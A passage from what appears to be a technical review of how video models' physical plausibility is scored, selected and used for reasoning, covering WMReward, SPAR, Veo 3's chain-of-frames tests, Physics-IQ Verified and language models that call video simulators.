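If four frames have the lists (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1), every step has length 1, so the length does not vary. The path turns by 0° and then 90°, an average of 45°. Higher values count as less plausible. The idea comes from neuroscience, where experiments on people and macaques suggest that the visual system represents natural videos as straighter paths than the raw pixels form.

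On the 650 matched pairs of LikePhys, the benchmark built for diffusion models, single encoders were right 78–81% of the time and the best diffusion model 56%. On IntPhys 2, the same encoders scored only 59–62%. This difference suggests that GEOPHYS measures irregular motion. Many LikePhys violations disrupt the motion, for example by putting frames in the wrong order, while the sets of four in IntPhys 2 remove most of the advantage of detecting irregular motion.

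For the same reason, GEOPHYS would probably struggle with the platform and the gap. A landing that obeys physics is also an abrupt change, and the platform contributes little to a measure of how frames differ because it looks the same in every frame.

An experiment meant to support GEOPHYS suggests the same conclusion. Internò and colleagues compared GEOPHYS with a brain signal that grows with the number of objects a person is tracking. When one object went behind a screen and two came out, both signals were higher than for the possible version. When two objects went in and one came out, both were lower. A measure of implausibility should rise in both cases, but GEOPHYS appears to follow the number of objects in view.

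### Choosing among a generator's videos

Some uses of surprise need no threshold. For example, a user can generate several videos from the same prompt or starting image, score each by surprise, and keep the least surprising. This only requires ranking the videos, so any prediction difficulty they all share cancels, as it does in matched pairs.

Jianhao Yuan, who also led the LikePhys project, and colleagues at Meta built a system called WMReward on this principle. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, compute average surprise over sliding windows, as in the V-JEPA tests, with eight frames of context and eight to predict, but replace the L1 distance with:

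*1 − cos(ẑ, z)*

Here *ẑ* is the predicted representation, *z* is the actual one, and *cos* is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

The simplest way to use this score is best-of-N selection, in which the program generates *N* videos and keeps the one with the lowest surprise. The kept videos follow a new distribution:

*q(x) ∝ p(x) · F(x)ᴺ⁻¹*

*p(x)* is the probability that the generator assigns to video *x*, and *F(x)* is the share of the generator's own samples that have higher surprise than *x*. With 16 candidates, a video with lower surprise than 90% of samples gets a weight of 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.2, while one with lower surprise than half of them gets 0.5¹⁵, or about 0.00003. Selection in effect combines two priors, with the generator proposing futures and V-JEPA 2 reweighting them. A future that the generator never produces cannot be selected,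 just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule.

WMReward can also steer the generator. During denoising, the program takes the current estimate of the finished video, computes its surprise, and calculates how to alter the noisy video *xₜ* to reduce it:

*direction = ∇ log p(xₜ) − λ ∇ surprise(x̂₀)*

The first term is the direction in which the noisy video becomes more probable, which the generator already supplies. The second pushes towards lower surprise, with strength *λ*. Here *x̂₀* is the estimate of the finished video. Early in denoising that estimate is blurry, so its surprise is a poor guide.

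Yuan and colleagues tested both methods on Physics-IQ, which scores a generated continuation by how closely it matches real footage of the same event:

| Generator | Starting material | One sample | Best of 16 | Best of 16 with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1 | Three seconds of video | 55.2 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| MAGI-1 | One image | 29.8 | 36.6 | 36.3 |
| Wan2.2 | One image | 38.3 | 44.4 | not tested |
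| Sora 2 | One image | 42.3 | 46.4 | not available |

Nearly all of the improvement came from selection. Steering alone left MAGI-1's scores almost unchanged. When the researchers replaced V-JEPA 2 with Qwen3-VL and asked it to judge each video's physics, selection changed the scores by less than a point.

Human judgments give weaker support for the gains. On Physics-IQ, people preferred the WMReward version of MAGI-1's videos for physical plausibility in 54.9% of the comparisons that were not ties, which is within the range of about 43% to 57% that chance alone could produce with 198 annotations. For videos made from text prompts, the figure was 59.3%. A second set of rates counts each tie as half a win, which should always bring a rate closer to 50%. These rates are instead further from 50%, at 58.7% and 69.6%, so at least one set does not follow its stated formula.

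WMReward also made videos follow their prompts less closely. On VideoPhy, a benchmark of text prompts about physical events, it raised the share of MAGI-1's videos that an automatic grader passed for physics from 25.0% to 33.1%, but lowered the share that matched the prompt from 54.4% to 44.8%. V-JEPA 2 does not take the prompt as input, so it can give a high score to a smooth video of the wrong event.

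Generation uses the most computing. One MAGI-1 video took 266 seconds on eight Nvidia H200 processors, and 16 candidates take 16 times as much computing. Steering multiplies the time by about five and doubles the memory. Best of 16 with steering therefore takes about 79 times as much computing as a single sample, or nearly six hours on those eight processors. It scores 1.7 points higher than selection alone.

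Internò and colleagues used GEOPHYS in the same role. Selecting from 16 MAGI-1 continuations of real video raised the Physics-IQ score from 50.0 to 64.5 with GEOPHYS and to 62.3 with WMReward. A selector that could see the real footage would have reached 72.9. GEOPHYS scores a video in 1.0 second, compared with 1.5 for WMReward, and uses about a fifth of the memory, but half a second hardly matters when each candidate takes minutes to generate. Their results for three other generators deserve little weight because different generators should not produce such closely matching scores. MAGI-1's smaller version, Wan2.1 and CogVideoX-5B have identical baseline scores, to three decimal places, on three of the four measures that make up Physics-IQ. The scores of the videos GEOPHYS chose are also identical across the three generators on those measures.

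Both selectors also favoured videos with less movement. A standard measure of movement was 0.096 for MAGI-1's ordinary samples, 0.040 for the videos chosen by either selector, and 0.066 for the videos closest to the real footage. Some of the movement the selectors removed was spurious, but they appear to have removed too much.

### Subtracting the error on a still frame

Two videos made from the same prompt do not always show the same scene. One may have a plain background and the other a cluttered one, in which case the general difficulty no longer cancels and the selector may simply pick the easier picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, correct for this by comparing each video with still versions of itself. They repeat its first frame to make one still clip and its middle frame to make another, and compute:

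*reward = average error on the still clips − error on the video*

Suppose a plausible video of a cluttered kitchen has an error of 0.50 and its still clips 0.55, while a less plausible video of a plain room has an error of 0.45 and its still clips 0.46. WMReward would choose the plain room because its error is lower, but SPAR, which subtracts the video's error from that of its still clips, would choose the kitchen, with a reward of 0.05 against 0.01. This correction is exact only if scene difficulty adds equally to the errors of the moving and still versions.

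The full method also gives extra weight to the quarter of patches with the largest errors, and less weight to brief peaks. In the average over a video's five windows, the two with the highest errors count for 2% each and the other three for 32% each. The reasoning is that physically possible events, such as an object suddenly coming into view, cause short bursts of error. Garrido and colleagues instead judged single videos by their maximum surprise, since a brief peak can also be the violation itself. A third adjustment compares predictions made from longer and shorter contexts.

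Zhang and colleagues gave each method the same three candidates per prompt, generated by MiniMax-H3. Automatic graders scored the results on PhyGenBench and VideoPhy-2 Hard, two sets of text prompts about physical events.

| Selection method | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGenBench | VideoPhy-2 Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.6 | 62.1 | 59.8 |
| GEOPHYS | 42.6 | 63.8 | 58.3 |
| WMReward | 42.9 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
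| SPAR, still-frame subtraction only | 43.5 | 64.2 | 60.6 |
| SPAR, full method | 44.5 | 65.0 | 62.8 |

The gains are small. On VideoPhy-2 Hard, the full method beat WMReward by three videos out of 180, and the subtraction alone did slightly worse than WMReward. On PhyGenBench, WMReward did no better than a random choice. In a questionnaire, twenty people rated the physical plausibility of SPAR's choices 4.08 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for WMReward's and 3.66 for a randomly chosen candidate.

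A control experiment raises a further doubt about VideoPhy-2 Hard. When Zhang and colleagues selected videos using only the still-frame part of the reward, which carries no information about movement, the score was also 62.8. The same selection scored 40.8 on Physics-IQ Verified, about the same as a random choice, so the evidence that SPAR responds to dynamics comes mainly from Physics-IQ Verified. Giving each video the still clips of another candidate lowered the score on that benchmark from 44.5 to 43.0, which supports matching each video with its own still frames.

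SPAR's settings also worked without adjustment on another generator, Wan2.2. With seven candidates, it scored 33.8 on Physics-IQ Verified, against 33.5 for WMReward and 29.9 for a random choice. Scoring should take little extra compute, because SPAR processes two still clips in addition to a video's five windows. As with WMReward, most of the compute goes to generating the candidates.

### Whether the reversal undermines selection

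The reversed ranking is an objection to WMReward and SPAR, but the poor accuracy of a fixed threshold is not, because a selector never needs a threshold. The videos of the sphere landing on the platform and passing through it share their first second, as two continuations of one clip would. If a generator produced both, a selector based on V-JEPA 2's surprise would tend to keep the impossible one. Subtracting still frames would not obviously help, because the two videos have the same first frame.

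Selecting candidates by surprise still improves Physics-IQ scores, which come from a comparison with real footage and so do not depend on what surprise measures. The most likely explanation, which no experiment has confirmed, is that a generator's candidates rarely differ as neatly as the platform clips do. Objects in generated videos often fade, merge or change shape, and V-JEPA's surprise was much better at detecting vanishing objects and changes of shape than violations of solidity.

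The critique does let us predict where selection will fail. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that surprise reflects visual factors other than physics and report failures on sudden events, such as a bottle overflowing or a lit match bursting a balloon. Like these events, a landing is sudden but obeys the laws of physics. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which WMReward and GEOPHYS had to choose among videos of a statue that should be turning on its base, and both picked one in which it hardly moves.

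Selecting among a few candidates is therefore reasonable for everyday generation, where a modest average gain is worth the computing, but poorly supported for footage of collisions, breakages or explosions. Steering needs more caution because it changes the video in whatever way lowers the score, and a lasting shift in colour or brightness can lower it without improving the physics. Adding pairs like the landing and the fall to a pool of candidates would show how often a selector discards the physically correct video.

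## Generated video as a way of working out what happens

A user can also predict what will happen in a scene by having a generative video model continue it. To find out whether a tower of blocks will fall, the user gives the model a photograph of the tower, generates a few seconds of video and checks whether the tower is still standing in the last frame.

On this view the video is itself the reasoning. Each frame is an intermediate state, and the last frame is the answer. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, call this "chain-of-frames". The name copies "chain-of-thought", the written intermediate steps that help language models solve problems. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can World Simulators Reason?*, express the idea as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

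*fᵢ = g(I, q, f₁, …, fᵢ₋₁)*

Here *fᵢ* is frame *i*, *I* is the input image, *q* is the question or instruction, and *g* is the video model. Each frame depends on all the frames before it, as each line of a calculation depends on the earlier lines.

The formula fits models that generate one frame after another, but not the many diffusion models that denoise a whole clip at once. The frames are useful in either case because a person or program can check each one.

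### A ball, a ramp and a gap

Suppose someone releases a small solid ball on a ramp, 20 cm above the ramp's lower end. The ramp levels out at the bottom and stops at a gap 37 cm wide. The shelf on the far side is 20 cm lower than the end of the ramp. Does the ball reach the shelf?

If the ball rolls without slipping, part of its energy goes into spinning, and it leaves the ramp at speed *v* = √(10*gH*/7), where *H* is the height of the release point and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. It then takes *t* = √(2*h*/*g*) to fall the height *h* to the shelf. Multiplying the two gives the distance it covers:

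*distance = √(20Hh / 7)*

The strength of gravity cancels out. With both heights at 20 cm, the ball covers about 34 cm and falls into the gap. The fall lasts a fifth of a second, or about five frames at 24 frames a second.

A rollout can get this wrong without any frame looking odd:

| What the video shows | Distance covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The ball rolls and falls as a real one would | 34 cm | Falls into the gap |
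| The ball leaves the ramp at the speed of a block sliding without friction | 40 cm | Reaches the shelf |
| The ball leaves at the right speed but takes eight frames to fall instead of five | 56 cm | Reaches the shelf |

In the second row the ball is only 18% too fast, which few viewers would notice. The gap may also become narrower while the ball is rolling, or the ball may pass through the edge of the shelf and still end up in the right place. A prompt such as "the ball jumps the gap" can also determine the outcome by telling the model what to show.

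### What Veo 3 could do

Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the best-known test of reasoning by video, using Google's generator Veo 3. They gave it a first frame and a written instruction, such as "The hand lets go of the object," and it generated an eight-second video. Veo 3 received no examples or extra training for any task, which is what "zero-shot" means in the paper's title. The study covers 62 tasks that the researchers judged by eye, with 12 videos each, and seven that they measured in more detail, for a total of 18,384 videos.

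Results on the physical tasks varied widely:

| Task | Successes out of 12 |
|---|---|
| A glass sphere rolls through a room, showing an inverted view of what is behind it | 11 |
| A hand lets go of a rock in water | 10 |
| A person drapes a silk scarf over a vase | 8 |
| A hand lets go of a bottle cap in water | 7 |
| Objects fall on Earth | 6 |
| Objects fall on the Moon | 6 |
| A Bunsen burner turns on, as a test of flammability | 3 |

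Twelve videos give only a rough estimate. Six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 21% and 79%.

One task was to retrieve a walnut from an aquarium. In 11 of 12 videos, a person got it out with a tool, but in ten of those something passed through the glass. Checking only the last frame would have counted these ten impossible solutions as correct.

Wiedemer and colleagues also list failures. A falling glass did not break, and righted itself after landing. Two colliding objects stopped on impact and then moved together as if something were pushing them. A golf ball went into a vase through a neck too narrow for it.

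### The best sample and the typical sample

Mazes are easier to grade because a program can follow the path in every frame and reject any video that crosses a wall. Wiedemer and colleagues used 50 random mazes of each size and generated ten videos per maze. On 5×5 mazes, Google's Veo 3 solved 78%, while Veo 2, released about three months earlier, solved 14%.

These percentages count a maze as solved if at least one of the ten videos was correct, a measure known as pass@10. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, then:

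*pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰*

Veo 3's 78% corresponds to a chance of success per attempt, *p*, of about 14%, and Veo 2's 14% to about 1.5%. If some mazes are easier than others, the average chance per attempt is higher than these estimates. Veo 3 clearly improved on Veo 2, but a typical Veo 3 video may still have been wrong more often than right.

A maze solver can discard bad attempts because checking a path is easy. In physical inference, however, picking out the correct video of the ball and the gap requires either already knowing the answer or trusting a second model to choose, as WMReward and SPAR do.

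Veo 3 tends to keep a scene moving after the task is complete, so for several tasks the researchers scored both the last frame and the best frame. The best-frame score measures what the model can produce, but a user does not know in advance which frame will be best.

Prompt wording also had a large effect. On a task that involved completing a symmetrical pattern, the researchers tried ten prompts with the same meaning, and success rates ranged from 8% to 48% for familiar shapes and from 4% to 68% for random patterns. They conclude that their scores are a lower bound on the model's ability, since a better prompt might always exist. That is a fair point about what the network has learned, but performance with an ordinary prompt is more relevant to someone who needs an answer to a new question.

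### The language model in front of the video model

Veo's online service includes a language model that rewrites each prompt before the video model receives it, so the language model could supply the answer. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that this probably happened for some tasks, including Sudoku, and they treat the rewriter and the video model as a single system.

As a check, the task images were also given to a language model alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task. Given the mazes as text, it did better than Veo 3 on small ones and worse on 9×9 ones.

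The check supports the claim that the video model contributes something to solving spatial puzzles. It does not cover the physical tasks, where the concern is greater because a language model could add the fact that rocks sink when it rewrites the prompt. The successes with the rock and the bottle cap are therefore weaker evidence about what Veo 3 learned from video.

### A benchmark for reasoning by video

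Liu and colleagues turned the idea into a benchmark, Gen-ViRe, released in November 2025 with 72 prompts in six categories, from matching colours to planning a task with several steps. Each of seven models generated five videos per prompt. The prompts give only the goal. In one, a robot must fetch paper towels from a kitchen, and the model has to infer from the image that a table and a stool are in the way.

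OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average, 0.560 out of 1, ahead of Hailuo-2.3 at 0.493, Wan-2.5 at 0.490 and Veo 3.1 at 0.486. Seedance-1.0-Pro averaged only 0.301 overall, but it led the category closest to physical reasoning, which covers motion and navigation, with 0.621 against 0.537 for Sora 2. Solving abstract puzzles and moving objects around a scene evidently take different skills. Sora 2's failures included a dog walking through a closed glass door, paper towels appearing from nowhere, and an object moving without anyone touching it.

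Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the videos and helped write the grading criteria, so the scores depend on how well it recognizes bad physics. This is still difficult for later language models. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos but only 64.6% of questions about the physics.

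### Comparing rollouts with filmed events

Filming what really happens avoids the need for a judge. Motamed, Culp and colleagues did this for the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They staged 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and filmed each from three angles. They ran and filmed each experiment twice because even careful repetitions differ.

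Each recording lasts eight seconds. Models that accept video receive the first three seconds, and models that accept only an image receive the last frame of those three seconds. Most models also receive a caption that describes the scene without revealing the outcome. The program compares the generated continuation with the real five seconds that followed.

The comparison starts by marking every pixel that changes noticeably from one frame to the next. Four measures follow:

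- the overlap between the areas where anything moved at any time
- the overlap frame by frame, which also depends on timing
- the overlap weighted by how much movement each area contained
- the average squared difference between the pixels themselves

Overlap here means the area covered in both videos divided by the area covered in at least one. If the real ball crosses 100 pixels, the generated ball crosses 80, and 60 are common to both, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. The final score is scaled so that the second real recording, compared with the first, scores 100.

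In January 2025 the best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given three seconds of video and 20.3 when given one image. The drop makes sense, since a still image does not show how fast anything is moving. The original Sora came last with 10.0.

Motamed and colleagues then tested whether models that made more realistic-looking videos also did better on physics. They showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked which was generated. It picked correctly for Sora only 55.6% of the time, close to guessing, which made Sora's videos the most realistic by this measure. Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and the physics score was −0.46 and not statistically significant. With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 in either direction would have been significant, so the result does not rule out a moderate link. It does show that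 a model's videos can look realistic and still score badly on physics. In one Runway Gen 3 video, every frame is sharp and believable, but when someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, a candle appears there and catches fire.

However, Sora scored low partly because its videos often cut to another shot when the prompt called for a fixed camera, which ruins any pixel-by-pixel comparison regardless of the physics.

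### Physics-IQ Verified

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark and found that much of the score came from such side issues. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or wrong prompts. In one, a tennis ball rolls towards a rubber duck, but the prompt did not specify its speed, so a model could reasonably have the ball stop short. Fifty-nine videos, including some of the 69, contained movement unrelated to the experiment, which the overlap measures counted.

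The researchers rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movement and changed the scoring. They treat a prompt as an exam question, so a person who reads it and sees the first frame should be able to predict the outcome, but the prompt must not state it. Each video now gets its own score:

*score = ¼ (v₁/r₁ + v₂/r₂ + v₃/r₃ + r₄/v₄)*

The first three terms use the overlaps. Each *v* compares the generated video with the first real recording, and each *r* compares the two real recordings. The last term uses the pixel error and divides *r* by *v*, because a smaller error is better. Each ratio is capped at 1. Suppose the two recordings have overlaps of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 and a pixel error of 0.002, while the generated video has overlaps of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 and an error of 0.008. The ratios are 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25, and the score is 34 out of 100.

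Real scores are in the same region. Each model generated four full sets of videos from a first frame and a prompt:

| Model | Original benchmark | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Wan2.2 fell from first place to third. Sora 2 gained the most, mainly because of better prompts. Using the corrected videos and the new scoring for both sets of prompts, its score rose from 15.7 with the old prompts to 26.5 with the new ones, largely because the new ones reduced unwanted camera movement.

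Sora 2 also changed over time. It scored 40.6 with the old prompts in October 2025, but the service of the same name scored 15.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues repeated the test to check the result but do not explain the drop. A score for an online model therefore needs a date. The highest recent score without selecting among a model's videos appears to be MiniMax-H3's 40.6, which Zhang and colleagues reported in November 2026 as the baseline for SPAR.

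Even after the revision, each recording of a real event shows only one outcome, so a different but physically valid continuation can lose points, as Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge. A video that gives the wrong answer could also score well. This could happen if a generated ball just reaches the shelf while the real one just misses it, because the two share nearly their whole path.

### Measuring the motion itself

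The newest physics test, from October 2026, needs no recordings. Gao and colleagues designed 40 tasks in which the laws of physics fix a ratio that is the same at any scale and any strength of gravity, and a program can measure that ratio in the generated video.

A thrown ball is the simplest example. Launched at angle *θ* and speed *v*, it reaches a height of *v²* sin²*θ* / 2*g* and lands at a distance of *v²* sin 2*θ* / *g*. The ratio of height to distance is tan *θ* / 4, which is 1/4 for a launch at 45 degrees. The program tracks the ball, measures both lengths in pixels and checks the ratio. For a rolling ball, it uses a mark on the surface to check that the forward speed equals the rate of spin times the radius.

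Most errors become scores through:

*s = 1 / (1 + |e| / a)*

Here *e* is the error and *a* is a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.20, which the test uses for pendulums of different lengths, a 20% error scores 50 out of 100 and a 40% error scores 33.

A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, separately scores each video from 0 to 100 on whether the required objects and events are visible and continuous. This consistency score makes up 15% of the total, and the physics score makes up 85%. If consistency is below 80, the physics score counts as zero. A video with perfect consistency and completely wrong physics therefore gets 15.

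Eight models generated four videos for each task. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.8, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.9 and Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super with 42.5. CogVideoX1.5-5B came last with 18.8. The averages hide large differences between tasks, including those that the ball and the gap depend on:

| Task | Best model | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 99.0 | 96.5 |
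| A solid ball rolling | 75.6 | 36.0 |
| A solid ball racing a hoop down a slope | 41.6 | 28.4 |
| Free fall | 34.5 | 26.6 |
| A thrown ball | 39.0 | 17.7 |
| A trip up and back down a rough slope | 28.8 | 14.9 |

The models are good at showing final states, such as where water settles, but poor at showing how a ball moves to its final position. In free fall, distance should grow with the square of time, even in slow motion. A Chinese news article about the test, 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026), reports that the free-fall videos averaged 98.75 for consistency and 13.88 for physics. In its examples from Seedance 2.5 and Wan2.2, the ball falls at a nearly constant speed. In the ramp example, an error like this can make the video show the ball clearing the gap.

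The measuring program seems sound on clean material, since it gave an average physics score of 97.5 to 480 simple animations that obeyed the relevant laws. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of videos of the same task, the program's ranking matched a human rater's 51.6% of the time, counting ties. Two people agreed with each other 56.6% of the time, and Qwen3.6-27B, judging the physics directly, matched the rater 43.4% of the time. People may be bad at spotting a wrong acceleration, which would make human agreement a weak standard for this kind of error.

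### What a low score does not reveal

Suppose a model's video wrongly shows the ball reaching the shelf. The model may usually get this right and have produced one bad sample, in which case resampling helps. The video may not follow the prompt, for example if it adds a hand that guides the ball, and rewording the prompt may help. Or the model may assign too high a probability to the ball reaching the shelf, so that most of its videos are wrong, and neither resampling nor rewording the prompt corrects this.

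Most of the tests average a few videos per scene into one number, which mixes these cases together. Four videos are too few to tell bad luck from a consistent error. A model that succeeds half the time on every task will, on average, fail all four attempts on one task in 16, or two or three of the 40 tasks in the October test. Pass@10 has the opposite problem, because it gives full credit to a model that is wrong nine times out of ten.

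A majority vote over many samples is more informative. Wiedemer and colleagues tried this on visual analogies, where Veo 3 had to apply a change shown in one pair of objects to another object. For reflections and rotations, both Veo models scored below chance, and the vote did worse as the number of videos grew because the most common outcome was wrong. Veo 3 turned or flipped the object around the wrong axis.

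Failures to follow the prompt are easier to distinguish from physical errors when graders score the two separately. In *WorldModelBench*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) had people rate videos from 14 models on following instructions, from 0 to 3, and on obeying five physical laws, with one point for each. Two models had almost the same total out of 10, 7.62 for Mochi and 7.61 for OpenSoraPlan, but Mochi was better at instructions (2.22 against 1.79) and worse at physics (4.14 against 4.35). The models are old, but the example shows that a single total can hide such differences.

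The October test only partly separates the two. In one task, floating ice melts in a glass, and the water level should stay the same. MiniMax-H3 scored zero because, according to 机器之心, the ice in its video did not melt. Since the model failed to produce the event, the result doesn't show whether it would wrongly make the water rise as the ice melted.

To test a model's distribution over futures directly, researchers would have to repeat an uncertain event many times and compare how often each outcome occurs in reality and in the rollouts. If a real ball reaches the shelf in 30 of 100 releases because the release point varies slightly, it should also reach the shelf in about 30 of 100 rollouts. Physics-IQ has two recordings of each experiment, which is enough to estimate how much real events vary but not how often each outcome happens. The other tests compare each video with a rule or a list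 of criteria. None of these tests can show whether a model is accurate if the ball reaches the shelf in 70% of its rollouts.

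## When a language model should consult a generated future

Several research groups use a multimodal language model to decide whether to trust a rollout, such as one that shows a ball clearing a gap. The language model reads the question and applies any rules, and the video model generates one way the scene could continue. A control policy, usually the language model itself, decides whether to generate a video and whether to accept what it shows.

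Consulting a generated future makes sense because many language models are poor at predicting physical change. *World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026) tested seven of them on physics problems with diagrams. Given the correct starting state, GPT-4o's accuracy was 19 percentage points higher when it also received the correct change than when it had to predict the change itself. Stronger models did not benefit in the same way, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 13 points lower with the change supplied.

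Bayes' rule shows how much a single rollout should count. Suppose the language model gives a 70% chance that a ball falls short of a shelf, and rollouts show the true outcome 60% of the time, whichever outcome that is. One rollout shows the ball reaching the shelf. The chance that it falls short is now 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 61%, so the answer should not change. If the language model first discards videos in which the gap narrows or the ball passes through something, and 80% of the remaining rollouts are right, the same calculation gives 37% and the answer should change.

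### Calling too rarely and trusting too much

*World Models Meet Language Models* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that can arise when a language model has access to a video model. "Simulation inertia" is the language model's failure to call the video model when a rollout would help. In the "forced-simulation paradox", the language model has to look at a rollout for every question, and its accuracy may stay the same or fall because some rollouts are plausible but wrong. Zhou, Tao and colleagues saw both problems when they connected Google's Gemini-3-Flash to Helios, a video generator, and gave Gemini spatial puzzles.

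Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found similar behaviour in nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. They compared each model with and without the option to simulate. In one set of tasks, a model controlled an agent that crossed a frozen lake, navigated a house, moved objects with a robot arm or pushed boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were always right. In the other set, a model answered spatial questions about pictures and could use Wan2.1 to generate a video.

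| Model | Agent tasks: share using the simulator | Success without → with access | Picture questions: share using the simulator | Accuracy without → with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% → 48% | 0% | 68% → 68% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% → 36% | 0.2% | 63% → 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% → 27% | 37% | 60% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% → 33% | 1.2% | 59% → 59% |

On the agent tasks, average success fell for six of the nine models, rose slightly for two and stayed level for one. The forecasts were perfect, so the drops must come from how the models used them. Requiring the models to simulate lowered average success on every agent task. In many failed runs, the model kept simulating and replanning without acting on the results.

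The picture questions provide little evidence about whether a generated video helps, because most models almost never requested one. GPT-5 never did, yet its scores on individual tests still changed by about a point, so changes of that size are not evidence that videos help or hurt. When models did request videos, they often wrote vague prompts and received ambiguous videos that confused them further. They also tended to request a video of the answer they already favoured, which can reinforce a wrong guess. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several candidate answers and keeping the one whose predicted details best match the picture.

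The newest model in that study was GPT-5, which is now more than a year old.

### Two sets of questions about the future

Zhou and colleagues built two sets of four-choice questions to train a model to make these decisions. Each question comes with a single picture taken before the outcome.

VRQABench has 4,636 questions about mazes and Sokoban puzzles, 636 of them for testing. A question might ask how many times the shortest route through a maze changes direction, or which way the first box has to move. A search program computes each answer from the puzzle's underlying data, and a language model only writes the wording. A smaller language model then answers each question twice with the options shuffled, and any question that model gets right both times is discarded.

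OpenWorldQA has 4,404 questions based on short real videos, and 500 of the questions are for testing. They cover 12 kinds of physical event, such as spilling, tipping over, sliding and chain reactions. Language models picked a frame from before the outcome and wrote the questions and wrong answers. People checked every question.

Some of the scores on OpenWorldQA before training are suspiciously low. Three Qwen models got all 42 questions on spatial relations and all 42 on tool use wrong, although guessing would get about ten right in each group. The filter that removed easy questions may have left mostly questions with wrong options that models of this kind tend to choose. If so, some of the improvement from training comes from no longer choosing those options, which has nothing to do with simulation.

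### Five decisions, with the true future visible only in training

The model that Zhou and colleagues trained, Qwen3.5-9B, makes up to five decisions per question:

1. whether to call the video model at all
2. what to ask it to show
3. whether to accept the resulting rollout, reject it or call it uncertain
4. how much weight to give the rollout against its own reasoning
5. which of the four answers to choose

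After a rejected or uncertain rollout it can write a new request, up to a limit of three videos.

Training had two stages. In the first, a Gemini-based system that had seen the true video and the answer wrote out examples of all five decisions, and Qwen3.5-9B learned to imitate them. In the second, Qwen3.5-9B worked through questions by itself. At each decision, the training program also tried the alternatives, let the model finish from there, and had a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, compare the result with the true video. Each attempt received a score:

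*score = (1 if the answer is right) − 0.05 × videos generated − 0.50 if it accepted a misleading rollout − 0.25 if it rejected a useful one*

A right answer scores 1 without a video, 0.95 after one useful rollout, and 0.45 after accepting a misleading rollout. The last score is low because the model was right by luck. A wrong answer without a video scores 0.

The program then shifts the model towards the better-scoring choices. Suppose that on some question calling the video model scores 0.95 and answering directly scores 0, and that Qwen3.6-27B gives the two choices equal probability beforehand. The formula then sets a target probability of 87% for calling. At test time the true video, the answer and the larger model are unavailable, and Qwen3.5-9B has only the picture, the question and whatever Helios generates.

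### What the training achieved

Merely giving a model access to Helios and instructions for using it hardly changed accuracy. Gemini-3-Flash went from 45.9% to 47.2% on VRQABench, a gain of eight questions, and from 48.2% to 49.6% on OpenWorldQA, a gain of seven. Training made far more difference:

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | VRQABench | OpenWorldQA | Questions with a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no videos | 33.2% | 39.8% | 0% |
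| Untrained, with access to Helios | 32.5% | 38.6% | not given |
| First training stage only | 61.8% | 59.6% | 23.0% |
| Both stages | 72.3% | 70.4% | 42.5% |
| Both stages, always calling Helios | 68.6% | 67.2% | 100% |
| Both stages, no check on the rollouts | 65.3% | 64.8% | 42.5% |

Calling the video model Helios for every question lowered accuracy by three to four points. Removing the step that accepts or rejects each generated video lowered it by six to seven, so judging the videos mattered more than choosing when to generate them. Choosing still mattered with a better video model. Replacing Helios with Wan2.2 raised accuracy slightly, but calling Wan2.2 for every question scored below calling Helios selectively.

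The option to request a second video hardly mattered, since the model used it on only 2% of questions. Helios also had an advantage on the puzzles because the version used there had been fine-tuned on VR-Bench, the collection they came from.

### How much of the gain comes from the videos

The first training stage accounts for 28.6 of the 39.1 points gained on VRQABench and 19.8 of the 30.6 on OpenWorldQA. It teaches the model the style of the questions and how to reason about them, as well as how to use videos. The second stage adds the remaining 10.5 and 10.8 points, but it also rewards right answers that the model reaches without generating a video.

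The fully trained model correctly answered 67.2% of the VRQABench questions and 66.6% of the OpenWorldQA questions that it attempted without a video. Both figures are higher than the first-stage model's scores on all questions. Because the model skips the video on questions it finds easier, they are not a fair estimate of what it could do without Helios. Still, a model that scored 33% and 40% before training can now answer most of these questions from the picture.

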